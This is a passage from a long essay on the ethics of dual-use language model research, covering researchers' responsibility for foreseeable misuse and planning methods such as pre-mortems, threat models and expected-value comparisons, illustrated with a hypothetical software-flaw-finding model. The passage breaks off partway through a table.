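On Feinberg's account, a research group gains little by never discussing misuse. A group that has not thought about a risk cannot impose it knowingly, but it can still be negligent. Feinberg counts hasty scrutiny, wilful blindness to the size of a risk, and failing to consider possible harm at all as forms of negligence. Even if the model does exactly what the group intended, the group can be at fault for a misuse it should have foreseen.

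It is hard to decide what researchers should have foreseen. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, and Heather Douglas thinks this test is easier to apply to scientists than to the public, because scientists work in close communities that regularly discuss the implications of their research. The drug-discovery company whose staff had never thought of misuse is an awkward case for her view. If most of their peers had not thought of it either, the staff met the standard of their community, but the whole community may have been careless.

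The philosopher John Forge takes a stricter view. According to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review of his book *The Responsible Scientist*, he argues that scientists are in a position to know that science affects people, so they cannot claim ignorance of this. But he concludes only that scientists "may" be responsible for outcomes they do not foresee, and we would need a separate argument to show how much they should try to foresee.

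### The misuser's own decision

Unlike a brush fire, which spreads by itself, fraud happens only when someone decides to commit it. That person's free choice comes between the researchers and the harm, which may seem to make the swindler alone responsible.

Courts do not always accept this reasoning. UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, describes a case in which a lawyer's negligence exposed the plaintiffs to possible fraud. The court found that a third party's fraud did not break the chain of causation between the negligence and the plaintiffs' loss. The comparison with research is imperfect, because a lawyer owes a duty of care to particular people and a researcher usually has no relationship with the eventual victims.

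Suzanne Uniacke, in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, proposes two conditions that apply more widely. A person is responsible for the bad effect of somebody else's action if she can reasonably foresee that effect when she acts, and if her action gives the other person the means or the opportunity. In one of her examples, both conditions hold for a bartender who knows when he takes the job that he will almost certainly one day serve somebody who then drives drunk, however careful he is. In another, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless somebody reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. The person who refuses can foresee the torture, but the refusal does not give the Gestapo the means to carry it out.

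Uniacke uses "responsible" to mean that a person has to take the effect into account and be able to justify what she did. A telephone company also foresees that criminals will use its telephones and provides them anyway. It is responsible in this sense, but neither it nor the bartender has necessarily done anything wrong.

Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, compares the scientist to somebody who leaves a pile of stones lying about, or describes how to make stones, but has not paid anyone to throw one through a window. In many places, leaving the stones would be morally neutral. If people nearby are looking for stones to throw, and the scientist should have known it, leaving them may be negligent, though Ehni thinks the degree of responsibility is low. Miller similarly holds that responsibility may shrink, but does not always disappear, when another person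 intervenes. He allows that there may be none if the harm was improbable, lay in the distant future and required the actions of many people in between.

Miller's exception would cover most theoretical papers about how language models work. A released model can be much closer to the harm because it may do part of the misuser's work, such as writing a fraudulent letter. Ehni's "low degree" of responsibility therefore seems too lenient for a capable model released without precautions.

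### If somebody else would have published

A researcher may accept all this and still argue that holding back is pointless because a rival will soon publish the same result. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom Ehni discusses, believed that science as a social system would eventually produce any truth, however undesirable, and that prohibitions would have little effect.

Thomas Douglas gives three replies. First, a year's delay might be enough to prepare regulations or defences. In January 2012, scientists who had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, along with others in the field, agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause was voluntary but lasted a year. Second, small delays may add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. Third, a scientist may have a reason not to join a group that wrongfully makes misuse possible, even if her own contribution changes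 nothing. Many people think they should reduce their carbon emissions for a similar reason.

The bird-flu pause shows that rival groups can delay research when they agree to stop together, but it is much weaker evidence that one group can delay it by stopping alone. The comparison with carbon emissions gives a researcher a reason not to contribute to harm herself, but her abstaining does not help the victims. So the objection is sometimes correct. When a group makes a minor change to a widely available model, the added risk is often close to zero.

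A researcher can justify the claim that publishing her work adds little risk only after she has checked whether a rival is one month or three years behind and whether existing models already do the same harm. Checking this requires much of the assessment that the claim was supposed to spare her. Even if publication is inevitable, she may be able to do something useful first, such as giving the people who will have to defend against the misuse a few weeks' notice.

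### Harm that the researchers did not intend

Researchers can also point out that they meant no harm. The most careful version of this defence is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. He believed that a private person must never intend to kill. But he argued that someone may cause an attacker's death in self-defence, because the defender intends only to save his own life and merely foresees that the attacker may die.

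The modern doctrine of double effect has four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The agent must not intend the bad effect. The good effect must come directly from the act, not from the bad effect. The good effect must also be important enough to outweigh the bad one. Uniacke illustrates these conditions with a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. If she swerves, she will avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, but she might kill a pedestrian. She may swerve because she does not intend to hit him, and her plan would succeed just as well if she missed him. She may not swerve towards him to save a dog, because saving a dog is not important enough to justify the risk to his life.

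A group that releases a language model for a legitimate purpose will usually meet the first three conditions. It doesn't intend anyone to commit fraud, and it doesn't need the fraud to achieve its aim. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because the group has to compare the benefit with the harm. Uniacke adds that an agent who can achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so, which is why the driver has to sound her horn. So a group that relies on double effect must find out how serious the misuse might be and whether the group can reduce it, which is close to what Bender and colleagues asked for in 2021.

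Uniacke does not think dual use is a typical case of double effect. The driver is almost certain to hit the pedestrian and will do so herself, whereas researchers are often unsure whether anyone will misuse their work. But Uniacke argues that people who supply the means of harm have a stronger duty to prevent it than people who merely happen to be able to help. Utilitarians reject the doctrine because they judge acts by their results and give no independent weight to intention, but they would still require researchers to weigh benefit against harm.

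### Joint work and competition

Hundreds of people may contribute to a large language model, and hardly any of them could prevent its misuse alone. Miller argues that people can still be jointly responsible. If five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies, each is fully responsible for the death, though no single stab was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Smaller contributions may bring less responsibility, so each scientist who worked on the human genome project, for example, might have only minimal responsibility for its results. Miller also separates responsibility for a harm from responsibility for failing to take adequate precautions against it, and he thinks many cases of dual use involve the second kind.

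Even when it is clear who is answerable, competition can prevent them from acting well. Miller describes a firm that ought to abandon a dangerous experiment but runs it because it expects a less scrupulous competitor to run it too. University groups compete for status and funding. Governments want their own industries to win, so he does not think people can rely on them to regulate adequately. Scientists in an authoritarian state can use what others publish openly and keep their own results secret. Miller considers remedies such as licences for dual-use techniques, compulsory training and limits on publication, none of which an individual researcher could impose on a whole field. Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir criticise Forge for largely ignoring such pressures and judging scientists as though they worked in isolation.

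Competitive pressure affects some duties more than others. A laboratory that withholds a model may lose customers or prestige to its rivals, so each laboratory has a reason to wait until the others agree to do the same. Writing down how somebody might misuse a model takes little effort and doesn't require anybody else's cooperation. Competition is therefore a serious objection to demanding that a researcher stop alone, but it gives researchers little reason not to plan for misuse.

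### Duties that a researcher can fulfil

Frida Kuhlau and colleagues (2008), in *Taking due care*, examined six duties proposed for life scientists as fear of bioterrorism grew. Using five criteria for what counts as preventable harm, they concluded that preventing bioterrorism and helping to respond to it are beyond life scientists' responsibility. They found it more reasonable to expect scientists to consider the possible negative implications of their research, protect access to sensitive materials, technology and knowledge, and report activities of concern, though they did not consider even these duties unconditional.

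The same division makes sense for language models. A researcher who builds a text generator has no general duty to prevent fraud, but she should consider how a fraudster might use it, keep unreleased weights secure, and tell someone if a collaborator seems to want to misuse them.

Kuhlau and colleagues limit the duty of prevention to harm that is foreseeable and "highly probable". This limit suits begging letters better than chemical weapons, because severe harm can warrant precautions even when it is unlikely. A landowner who lights a brush fire next to a village, for example, should take precautions even if the fire will probably stay in the field. Negligence law also takes severity into account. According to the Queensland Law Handbook, a court in Queensland deciding whether someone should have taken precautions considers the probability and likely seriousness of the harm, the burden of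 the precautions, and the social usefulness of the activity.

Ehni discusses more demanding duties, including giving up some research, searching systematically for dangerous applications and keeping results secret. He treats them as imperfect duties, Kant's term for duties that are binding but leave room for judgement about when and how to fulfil them. Rational people could not want a rule that research must never stop, since the research might harm them, but no general rule determines which projects should stop. He also wants scientific institutions to take over as much of the burden from individuals as possible.

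*Between Scylla and Charybdis*, a paper on data management in the life sciences, criticizes discussions of scientists' duties for treating data as separate packets that move along a straight path, with the scientist as gatekeeper. Language researchers often share code, data and early versions of a model with collaborators long before they publish, so there may be no single point at which they can control access.

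### Who should judge the risk?

A researcher can consider the implications of her work conscientiously and still get them wrong. Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, use this point to argue against what they call the maximalist claim, that scientists alone are responsible for dealing with misuse because they are well placed to foresee it. They also reject the view that scientists are exempt from responsibility, since the benefits of science do not always outweigh the risks. But they argue that the precautionary principle gives scientists little guidance, and that scientists who weigh risks against benefits will make mistakes because of bias and limited knowledge. They would divide the responsibility between scientists and others who are more likely to reach an unbiased and comprehensive conclusion.

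A team that has spent two years on a model wants to release it, which plausibly biases its judgement of the risks. Its members may also know a great deal about the model and almost nothing about organised crime. Thomas Douglas adds that dividing the work could be more efficient. Doctors do their best for the patient in front of them while other institutions allocate the health budget, and scientists might similarly concentrate on science while a specialist agency assesses misuse. The agency could employ security experts and assess a whole class of research at once.

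He accepts the argument only with two reservations. First, scientists can leave the work to others only if the others do it, and when he wrote, ethics committees generally looked at how researchers treated their subjects, not at what might happen to the results. Second, even with an ideal agency, society would be safer if scientists did at least a cursory check, which would take very little effort, whenever there was a clear and severe risk.

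*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) argues that few, if any, of the parties responsible for such research are fulfilling their duties. In an invented case, a virologist warns her university's safety committee about the dangers of her own influenza study. The committee, short of time and training, approves the study without consulting an outside expert. She decides that she may have been overthinking it, and a journal then publishes the results without raising the risks. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that oversight concentrates on lists of known dangers and neglects the areas where new ones are most likely to arise. Such a list could easily miss a general-purpose model that acquires hacking skills nobody trained it for.

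Guidelines at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) favour having researchers assess their own work, because they know the subject best, and make the head of department responsible for the process. This has the advantage that a specific person must ensure an assessment happens. But the researchers are still judging themselves, so the arrangement does not address the bias that worries Lev and Keren. Kuhlau's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research*, proposes that the scientific community create permanent opportunities for researchers and others to deliberate together.

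Under any of these arrangements, the researchers have to start the process. An outside body cannot assess a project it does not know about, and if it learns of a model only after training is finished, it is too late to suggest different training data. The case for planning in advance is therefore stronger than the case for any particular decision about release. It remains unsettled how likely a harm must be to justify giving up a benefit, and how long a small group must spend looking for potential harms.

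It is also unclear what a researcher should do if the outside body approves a release that she still believes is too dangerous. If she is right about the risk and releases the model anyway, she is reckless by Feinberg's definition, even with that body's approval.

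## How can a research group plan for misuse before it starts?

Suppose five people at a university have a year of funding to build a language model that finds and repairs software flaws. They plan to fine-tune an open-weight model on old flaws and the maintainers' repairs, test it on current open-source programs, and then release the weights so that volunteer maintainers can use the model for free. Attackers could also use it to find flaws and break into systems. Break-ins can do a great deal of damage, and nobody can recall the weights after release, so the project needs a plan for misuse.

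At the start, the group has a grant proposal and a vague idea that criminals might use the model. It needs a few misuse scenarios, which are written accounts of who might misuse an artefact, for what purpose, by what steps and with what result. Bender and colleagues recommended "pre-development exercises" to check, among other things, whether a planned model supports the values of its stakeholders. The group can use a pre-mortem to collect its members' worries, value-sensitive design to identify people it has overlooked, a checklist to catch omissions, and threat modelling to work out which of the feared misuses someone could actually carry out.

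### Assuming that the project has failed

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed the technique in 2007, and *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) recommends it as a remedy for overconfidence. The experts settle on a plan and imagine that it failed. Each expert gives reasons individually before the group sees everyone's answers. The team then changes the plan to address the reasons it finds most convincing.

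People write alone because the first person to speak in a meeting tends to set the subject. A doctoral student may also be reluctant to tell a professor, in front of colleagues, that the professor's project could help burglars. Assuming the failure makes such concerns easier to raise, since nobody has to argue that failure is likely.

If the head of a research group asks her colleagues only to imagine that the project has failed, most will explain why the model didn't work. She has to ask about misuse specifically. She might ask them to imagine that it is two years after the release, the model works as well as they hoped, and somebody has used it, or something else the project produced, to do serious harm. They then write down what happened. The exercise takes an hour or two.

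*A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) adds two steps. For each failure, the team works backwards to find what might have changed the result. The team then considers how the history of related designs might repeat itself in the current project. The repair group could look at fuzzers, which helped attackers as well as defenders.

Four of the five people in the repair group describe criminals downloading the model and using it to find flaws. The fifth, who looks after the data, imagines a failure before the release. In her account, the project's tests find dozens of serious flaws in current programs, and someone steals the list from a shared folder before anyone has repaired them. None of the others had considered that the project would produce such a list.

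An ordinary pre-mortem looks for only one kind of mistake. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, uses a pre-mortem prompt in which the model must imagine that the consensus forecast was much too high, and then that it was much too low. A research group can likewise imagine that it was too cautious. The repair group, for example, could imagine that it withheld its model while attackers used other tools to find flaws that maintainers could have repaired with it. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse among the ways AI could turn out very badly, but its author also worries about precautions that would restrict advanced AI to "the blessed few", and wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks.

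### People who never touch the model

The information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop value-sensitive design in the 1990s. A team that uses it first lists the direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and the indirect stakeholders, who are affected when others use it. The team then finds out what these people care about, preferably by asking them, looks for conflicts, and changes the design accordingly.

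Victims of misuse are usually indirect stakeholders, so researchers who think only about users will overlook them. The repair group's direct stakeholders include maintainers and security students. Its indirect stakeholders include a dentist who uses an old appointment program and the patients whose records are in it, none of whom will ever hear of the model.

The team can explore how such people might fare by writing a value scenario, a short story that follows the technology through several years of everyday use by many people, including the unpleasant parts. In the repair group's story, the model finds a flaw in the appointment program and the maintainer publishes a repair within a week. But the man who installed the program at the practice has retired, and nobody there knows how to update it. A burglar reads the published repair, works out what it fixed and breaks in. The group had assumed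 that a repaired flaw was harmless, but the story shows that the repair protects only people who install it.

Envisioning Cards, which Friedman and Hendry described in 2012, serve the same purpose with less writing. The team takes a card and discusses its prompt, which concerns stakeholders, values, time or how widely people might use a technology. A card about widespread use might lead the repair group to consider what would happen if every maintainer and every attacker had the model. In *Blip*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) mention similar decks, such as the Tarot Cards of Tech. They warn that such methods require some knowledge of the topic, and that the consequences a team envisions can vary with its members' backgrounds; a team of computer scientists, for example, may not know that dental practices rarely update their software.

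Value-sensitive design also fits misuse awkwardly, because it counts a burglar who downloads the model as a direct stakeholder, though the group has no wish to support his values. The method is good at identifying who could get hurt and what they would lose, but it was not designed to work out what an intelligent opponent would do.

### The eight-question checklist

Kaffee and colleagues wrote a checklist for language researchers to use when they choose a project and again before they publish. The questions, slightly shortened, are:

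1. Did you explicitly outline the intended use of the artefacts you create?
2. Can companies or governments use any of them for surveillance?
3. Can any of them have a military application?
4. Can anyone use them to harm or oppress any group in society, particularly a marginalised one?
5. Can anyone use them to manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation?
6. Did you use your institution's resources, or others, to limit misuse?
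7. Has your institution given you ethics training that covered misuse of your research?
8. Did your institution's ethics board review the artefacts for dual use and approve them?

The questions come from a survey that Kaffee and colleagues ran in 2022. They sorted the harms that 48 researchers and practitioners described and kept those that apply to many kinds of language research. They left out plagiarism because it was too specific, and crime because it was too broad and the other questions could cover it.

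The checklist leaves out crime, which is a problem for the repair group because the person most likely to misuse its work is a thief. A generous reader could count burglary under question 4, since its victims are a group of some kind, but someone going through the list quickly might answer no. Kaffee and colleagues meant question 1 to bring out the full range of a researcher's concerns, but it covers only the intended use. The repair group could write "finding and repairing flaws" and truthfully answer yes without expressing any concern. A group that adopts the checklist should probably add a question about crime and one about misuses that the other questions don't cover.

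Questions 2 to 5 also have no threshold. Almost any text-processing tool could help with surveillance, so a yes is of little use to the group until someone explains how. Kaffee and colleagues describe checklists as a starting point and acknowledge Widder and Nafus's criticism that checklists shift responsibility away from the people who create software. They defend short checklists by citing medicine, where simple ones seem to work best at reducing human error.

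The last three questions have a use the others lack, because a truthful answer may embarrass the institution. If a university offers no training on misuse and its ethics board never considers the subject, every group that fills in the checklist must record that. It makes sense to answer the eight questions after the pre-mortem, so that their categories do not narrow what people think of.

### From a worry to a sequence of steps

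A list of worries doesn't tell a group which ones to act on. Threat modelling, which comes from computer security, takes one worry at a time and turns it into a sequence of steps that people can check. The group has to describe:

- the actor, including skills and money
- the actor's goal
- the steps from the start to the harm
- the step at which the artefact helps
- what the actor could use instead.

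How much an artefact can add depends largely on who the actor is. *Dark Speculation* (2025) draws on Holden Karnofsky's point that hardly any of the people who know how to make a biological weapon want to use one. AI could change this by giving people who want to use such a weapon the skills to make it. An artefact that supplies a skill is therefore most dangerous in the hands of someone who has a motive and lacks only that skill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions a classification that separates weaponisation by criminals from weaponisation by states. This distinction is sensible for the repair group because a well-funded intelligence agency already employs people who find software flaws and would gain less from a university's model than a gang would.

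Breaking the worry into steps shows where help matters. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did. Suppose an attacker faces four steps, with chances of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The whole attack then has a 0.036 chance of success, or about one in 28. A model that raises the second chance from 0.1 to 0.5 is a serious problem, because it makes the attack five times as likely to succeed. A model that makes the first step certain also helps attackers, but it hardly matters because the overall chance rises only to 0.04.

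To estimate expected harm from there, analysts also need the number of attackers, how often each one tries and how much damage a success does. AI can affect all four quantities. If an easier second step also doubled the number of attackers, the expected harm would be ten times as great. A university group won't have good figures for any of this, but rough guesses can still help it find the step that holds most attackers back, which is the one to ask about when comparing the artefact with existing tools.

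That comparison gives the uplift. If a free program already does the job equally well, the release adds almost no uplift, even if the scenario is frightening. In a worksheet from BlueDot Impact, students also write down how far today's AI is from the capability an attack requires, how the attacker would get access to it, and what signs would appear first.

Scenarios can mislead as well as inform. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, criticise policymakers who use fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI, and describe abandoning probabilistic thinking as a common tactic. A vivid story about a blackout can easily distract from a dull but much likelier one about stolen dental records. The threat model offers some protection because the writer must name steps and alternatives that others can dispute. *Dark Speculation* goes further by combining written scenarios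 with numerical estimates, but neither approach improves a poor guess about the attacker.

### A plan for the software-repair model

The repair group now has about a dozen worries, and it drops all but two. For instance, students might use the model to cheat on a programming course, but the harm would be small and they have other ways to cheat. The group describes the two remaining scenarios in general terms, because a detailed scenario could help an attacker.

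In the first scenario, the group finds serious flaws in widely used programs during its tests. It reports them, but the maintainers are volunteers and some take months to respond. Meanwhile, an extortionist steals a group member's password, copies its list of the flaws and attacks several dozen small organisations before the repairs are ready.

In the second scenario, a gang with ordinary programming skills downloads the model after its release and runs it on a program that thousands of small organisations use and hardly anyone maintains. The gang finds a flaw, tells nobody, and turns it into an attack with other tools and some work of its own. It then demands money from hundreds of victims.

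The group ranks the stolen list first, although the second scenario could hurt far more people. Password theft is common, the danger begins within weeks, and the thief gets something he could not easily get elsewhere. The group does not know how much the released model would add, because the model does not exist yet and may turn out no better than free ones. It therefore treats the ranking as provisional and has to find this out before it decides about release.

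| | Stolen list | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Step where the project helps | Supplies unrepaired flaws ready-made | Finds flaws |
| What the attacker could use instead | Older flaws that victims have not repaired | Free models, fuzzers |
| Early warning sign | An account other than the three authorised ones tries to open the list | The model finds at least ten more flaws than the best free model in a fixed test of 100 |
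| Who acts | The engineer locks the list the same day, and the head of the group alerts the maintainers within 24 hours | The doctoral student who runs the test stops the release until the head of the group and an outside security expert both agree in writing to resume it |

A useful warning sign must appear while someone can still act on it. News that criminals are using the model would be a poor one, because by then the group could only help repair the damage. The sign for the second scenario is therefore a test result from before the release. The margin of ten flaws is arbitrary. Writing it down before anyone has seen a score matters more than the exact number, because people with a good result and a conference deadline will be tempted to accept a somewhat higher figure.

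The group lets the student who runs the test stop the release because she will see the result first. The plan includes an outside expert because the head of the group wants the release to go ahead. Each person has a named deputy, since a plan that depends on one engineer fails when that engineer is away.

The exercise changes the project before it begins. The group will now test the model only on programs whose maintainers have agreed to respond to reports promptly, and it will delete each flaw from the list once a fix is released. It also asks the funder for a little money to run the model on a university server, in case it decides to keep the weights private. Dividing a limited budget among such measures requires a separate calculation.

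### Do the exercises turn up more risks?

Most of the research on these methods concerns pre-mortems, and much of it comes from people who developed or promoted them. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* gives the best-known figure, stating that imagining an event has already happened can increase people's ability to identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. It attributes the figure to a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington and to Klein. A version quoted in *The premortem* says people "correctly" identify the reasons, which is a much stronger claim. People can list 30% more reasons without any of the additional ones being right, and nobody can confirm a reason until the outcome is known. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a pre-mortem makes researchers better at predicting misuse.

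In an experiment reported in 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins compared the pre-mortem with other techniques. They had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. *The premortem* reports that students who imagined the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem condition.

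Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, which is plausible for most plans, but the experiment did not establish it. Confidence may have recovered because the students had found good solutions, or merely because proposing solutions made them feel better. The students were also judging someone else's plan, and a research group that has fought for its funding may be harder to discourage.

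Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held a pre-mortem early in a year-long project to develop a game. On average, a team came up with 17.8 distinct reasons why its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Since all ten teams used the technique, the study doesn't show how many reasons they would have found without it. Many of the reasons were about games that were too complicated, with too many levels for example, but surprisingly few teams made their design simpler. Likewise, a research group that foresees the misuse of its model could easily release it anyway if it is very attached to doing so, which is a good reason to settle in advance who can stop a release.

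The longest experience with pre-mortems comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years of projects there and concluded that the technique had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. These were real projects with money at stake, but the reviewers were practitioners who already favoured the method.

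Showing researchers what has gone wrong before can also help them. Pang and colleagues built Blip, a website with about 5,700 short summaries of undesirable consequences of technology. A program extracts the summaries from magazines such as Wired and sorts them by the part of life affected. In one study, nine computer science researchers first listed the consequences they could think of in their own field or find by searching online. With Blip, they added seven more on average. In a second study, six researchers used Blip to look for consequences relevant to their current projects. All six found several, taking less than 15 minutes on average.

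Seven more items is a substantial addition, but the studies were small, and the figure counts only additions to what people had already listed, so it could not have been negative. More time with any decent source might also have added a few. The summaries cover accidents and side effects as well as misuse, and they include only harms that a journalist has already written about. A website like this would remind the repair group of stolen data and old software, but it would not include a crime that nobody has committed yet.

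Researchers can also ask a language model for suggestions. Pang and colleagues avoided this because earlier attempts had produced rather generic results. Models have improved much since then, and in 2026 Hashemi and colleagues got models to turn ordinary papers into specific proposals for misuse. A list of such proposals might usefully supplement a team's own, provided that people check it and store it carefully.

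None of these studies compared a team's scenarios with misuse that later occurred. A better experiment would give similar teams the same language model project, have some of them use a pre-mortem or a threat model, and ask specialists in fraud and burglary to judge the scenarios without knowing which method produced them. Until someone does this, the main argument for the methods is that they take only a day or two, and finding one list of flaws that the team had overlooked would justify that time.

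### A pre-mortem on a terrorist attack

In October 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues applied the idea to AI-enabled terrorism. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* assumes that such an attack will happen and examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. The paper includes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

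Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that an attack counts as "major" if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds come from the definitions of critical incidents and risks in certain AI laws. Setting them in advance means nobody can argue afterwards that an attack was too small to count. Casper hopes the work will help prevent an attack or, failing that, lead to a quicker and better-informed discussion afterwards, so that there isn't a second one.

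He also said that the model involved would probably be either a frontier model with closed weights and poor safeguards or an open-weight model. This prediction is less bold than it sounds because, among frontier models, it leaves out only closed ones with good safeguards, and after a successful attack people would be inclined to conclude that the safeguards had been poor. A prediction of this kind needs a definition of "poor" written before the attack.

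"AI-enabled" needs the same treatment. Juelich (2026), one of Casper's co-authors, reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and day-to-day operations. If groups like this use AI routinely, it will have played some part in most of their attacks, including those they could have carried out without it. Investigators would have to judge how much the AI had helped.

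The predictions concern how an attack might happen, so even if all nine came true, they would not show that the authors were right about how likely it was. And if governments and companies took the advice and prevented the attack, nobody could test the predictions. Still, falsifiable predictions are better than the usual warning that terrorists may misuse AI, which no event could refute. A research group can copy the practice by adding a sentence to each scenario about what would show it to be wrong. For its second scenario, the repair group might write that the scenario is wrong if a gang given the model finds no more flaws than it could with free tools.

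The main difference from Klein's exercise is that participants in an ordinary pre-mortem can change the plan immediately. Casper and his colleagues can only recommend changes to companies and governments, which may ignore them.

### Testing the worst case before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it tested how dangerous the model could become if someone with bad intentions altered it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how the company's researchers made versions of the model that were as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with other models.

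OpenAI first compared the adapted versions of gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models. It had already judged that o3 was below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which it regards a capability as a serious danger. The adapted versions performed worse than o3, which suggests that they were also below that level. OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that anyone could already download, and found that it might marginally increase what such models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

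This approach uses an experiment to answer the threat-modelling question about existing alternatives. It is much more informative than testing the unmodified model, since attackers can retrain an open-weight model. But the result depends on how well OpenAI managed to make the model dangerous. Someone with better data or a later technique may get further, and the weights will still be available to them. The study also covers only two kinds of harm and leaves out fraud and disinformation.

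Comparing a model with what is already available has another weakness. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Every developer can truthfully report that its release adds very little danger, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first. Comparing each model with a fixed level of danger, as OpenAI also did, avoids this problem as long as nobody changes the level.

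A university can run the same kind of comparison on a smaller scale. The repair group's test of 100 flaws provides part of it, but it measures only the model the group plans to release, which a gang might train further. The group could therefore ask its outside expert to spend a week improving the model as an attacker would and then repeat the test. The group would have to guard the altered version closely and delete it afterwards, because it would be more dangerous than anything else the project had produced.

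### Planning early and looking again

OpenAI could run its test only because the model already existed, and by then choosing a different project or different training data would have wasted most of the work. At the beginning, these choices take almost no effort to change. The repair group needed only one meeting to decide which programs to test on. If it had waited until the model was finished, the list of flaws would have been in the shared folder for months.

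But early plans rest on guesses. On its first day, the repair group can't know how good its model will be, which skills the model will pick up by accident, or what other models people will be able to download a year later. Kaffee and colleagues note that potential harms are often easier to identify once the artefacts exist, and they designed their checklist partly for the later stages of research.

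A group therefore has to plan at least twice, and it helps to set the date of the second meeting at the first. Kaffee and colleagues suggest that researchers could consider dual use at the proposal stage through pre-registration, in which they file their plans before they collect results. Pre-registration would also leave a dated record of what the group expected, which makes it harder to forget an inconvenient scenario later. Some events should bring the second meeting forward, such as an unexpected jump in a test score or a decision to release something that was not in the original plan.

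In the tenth month, the repair group runs its test. Its model finds 61 of the 100 flaws and the best free model finds 44, so the doctoral student stops the release. Misuse of the model now ranks above theft of the list, reversing the earlier order. A thief would gain little from the list because maintainers have repaired nearly everything on it, but a gang with the model would find flaws that free tools miss. The head of the group and the outside expert agree to let maintainers use the model through the university's server for six months, then repeat the comparison with the free models available by then. They can offer this because the group asked for the server in its first month, before it had a model to run.

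## How should effort be divided among ways of reducing harm?

A plan to reduce harm from misuse usually contains more measures than a research group has time for. The five people building the software-repair model could filter its training data, make users apply for access, help maintainers with repairs, or withhold the weights. Time spent on one measure leaves less for the others and for the research, so to choose sensibly they have to compare how much harm each would prevent.

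Thomas Douglas's chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, sets out a common way to compare options. Researchers list the possible outcomes of each option and the ways those outcomes could combine. They give each combination a value and a probability, multiply the two, add up the results for each option and choose the one with the highest total.

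His example is a scientist who could discover how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The discovery has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The attack is a tenth as likely as the vaccine but would kill twenty times as many people as the vaccine would save, so the expected loss is 5,000 lives and the expected gain is 2,500. By this method, she should not start the research.

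The example assumes that nobody else will make the discovery. Douglas drops this assumption for real cases, because somebody else may produce the same knowledge if the scientist does not. The scientist should then weigh the difference between two gambles, doing the research and not doing it.

### What a release adds

For a single kind of misuse, that difference is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = (p₁ − p₀) × H

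Here p₀ is the chance of the misuse without the release, p₁ is the chance with it, and H is the harm the misuse would do.

Suppose the repair group applies this to a gang that uses its model to break into small organisations. All the figures are invented. The group puts p₀ at 2%, because gangs already have free models and fuzzers, and p₁ at 5%. It puts H at 1,000 units, where one unit is the damage from a break-in at one small organisation. The release adds (0.05 − 0.02) × 1,000 = 30 units of expected harm to the 20 expected without it, for a total of 50.

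The group considers two measures. The first is gated access, which means keeping the weights on a university server and letting maintainers apply for accounts. This would take 40 hours to set up and halve the added probability of harm, lowering p₁ to 3.5% and expected harm from 50 units to 35. The second is to spend 100 hours helping maintainers finish repairs and helping small organisations install them, which would cut H by 20%. This would reduce expected harm by 10 units if done first, but by only 7 if done after gated access.

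Gated access prevents 0.375 units of harm per hour of work and help for defenders at most 0.1, so the group should set up gated access first. It can then decide whether preventing another 7 units by helping defenders is worth 100 hours. If it does both, the expected harm falls to 28, which is still 8 above the level without any release, so the model's benefits have to outweigh those 8 units to justify releasing it.

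Help for defenders also protects people against attacks that don't involve the group's model. When done first, it reduces harm by 10 units, 6 from the harm that the release adds and 4 from the harm that already existed. A group that considered only its own marginal risk would undervalue this work.

### When the estimate is badly wrong

The least reliable figure is p₁, because nobody has released the model yet. The table shows the results if p₁ is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, assuming that gated access halves whatever change the release makes.

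| Units of harm | p₁ = 0.5% | p₁ = 5% | p₁ = 50% |
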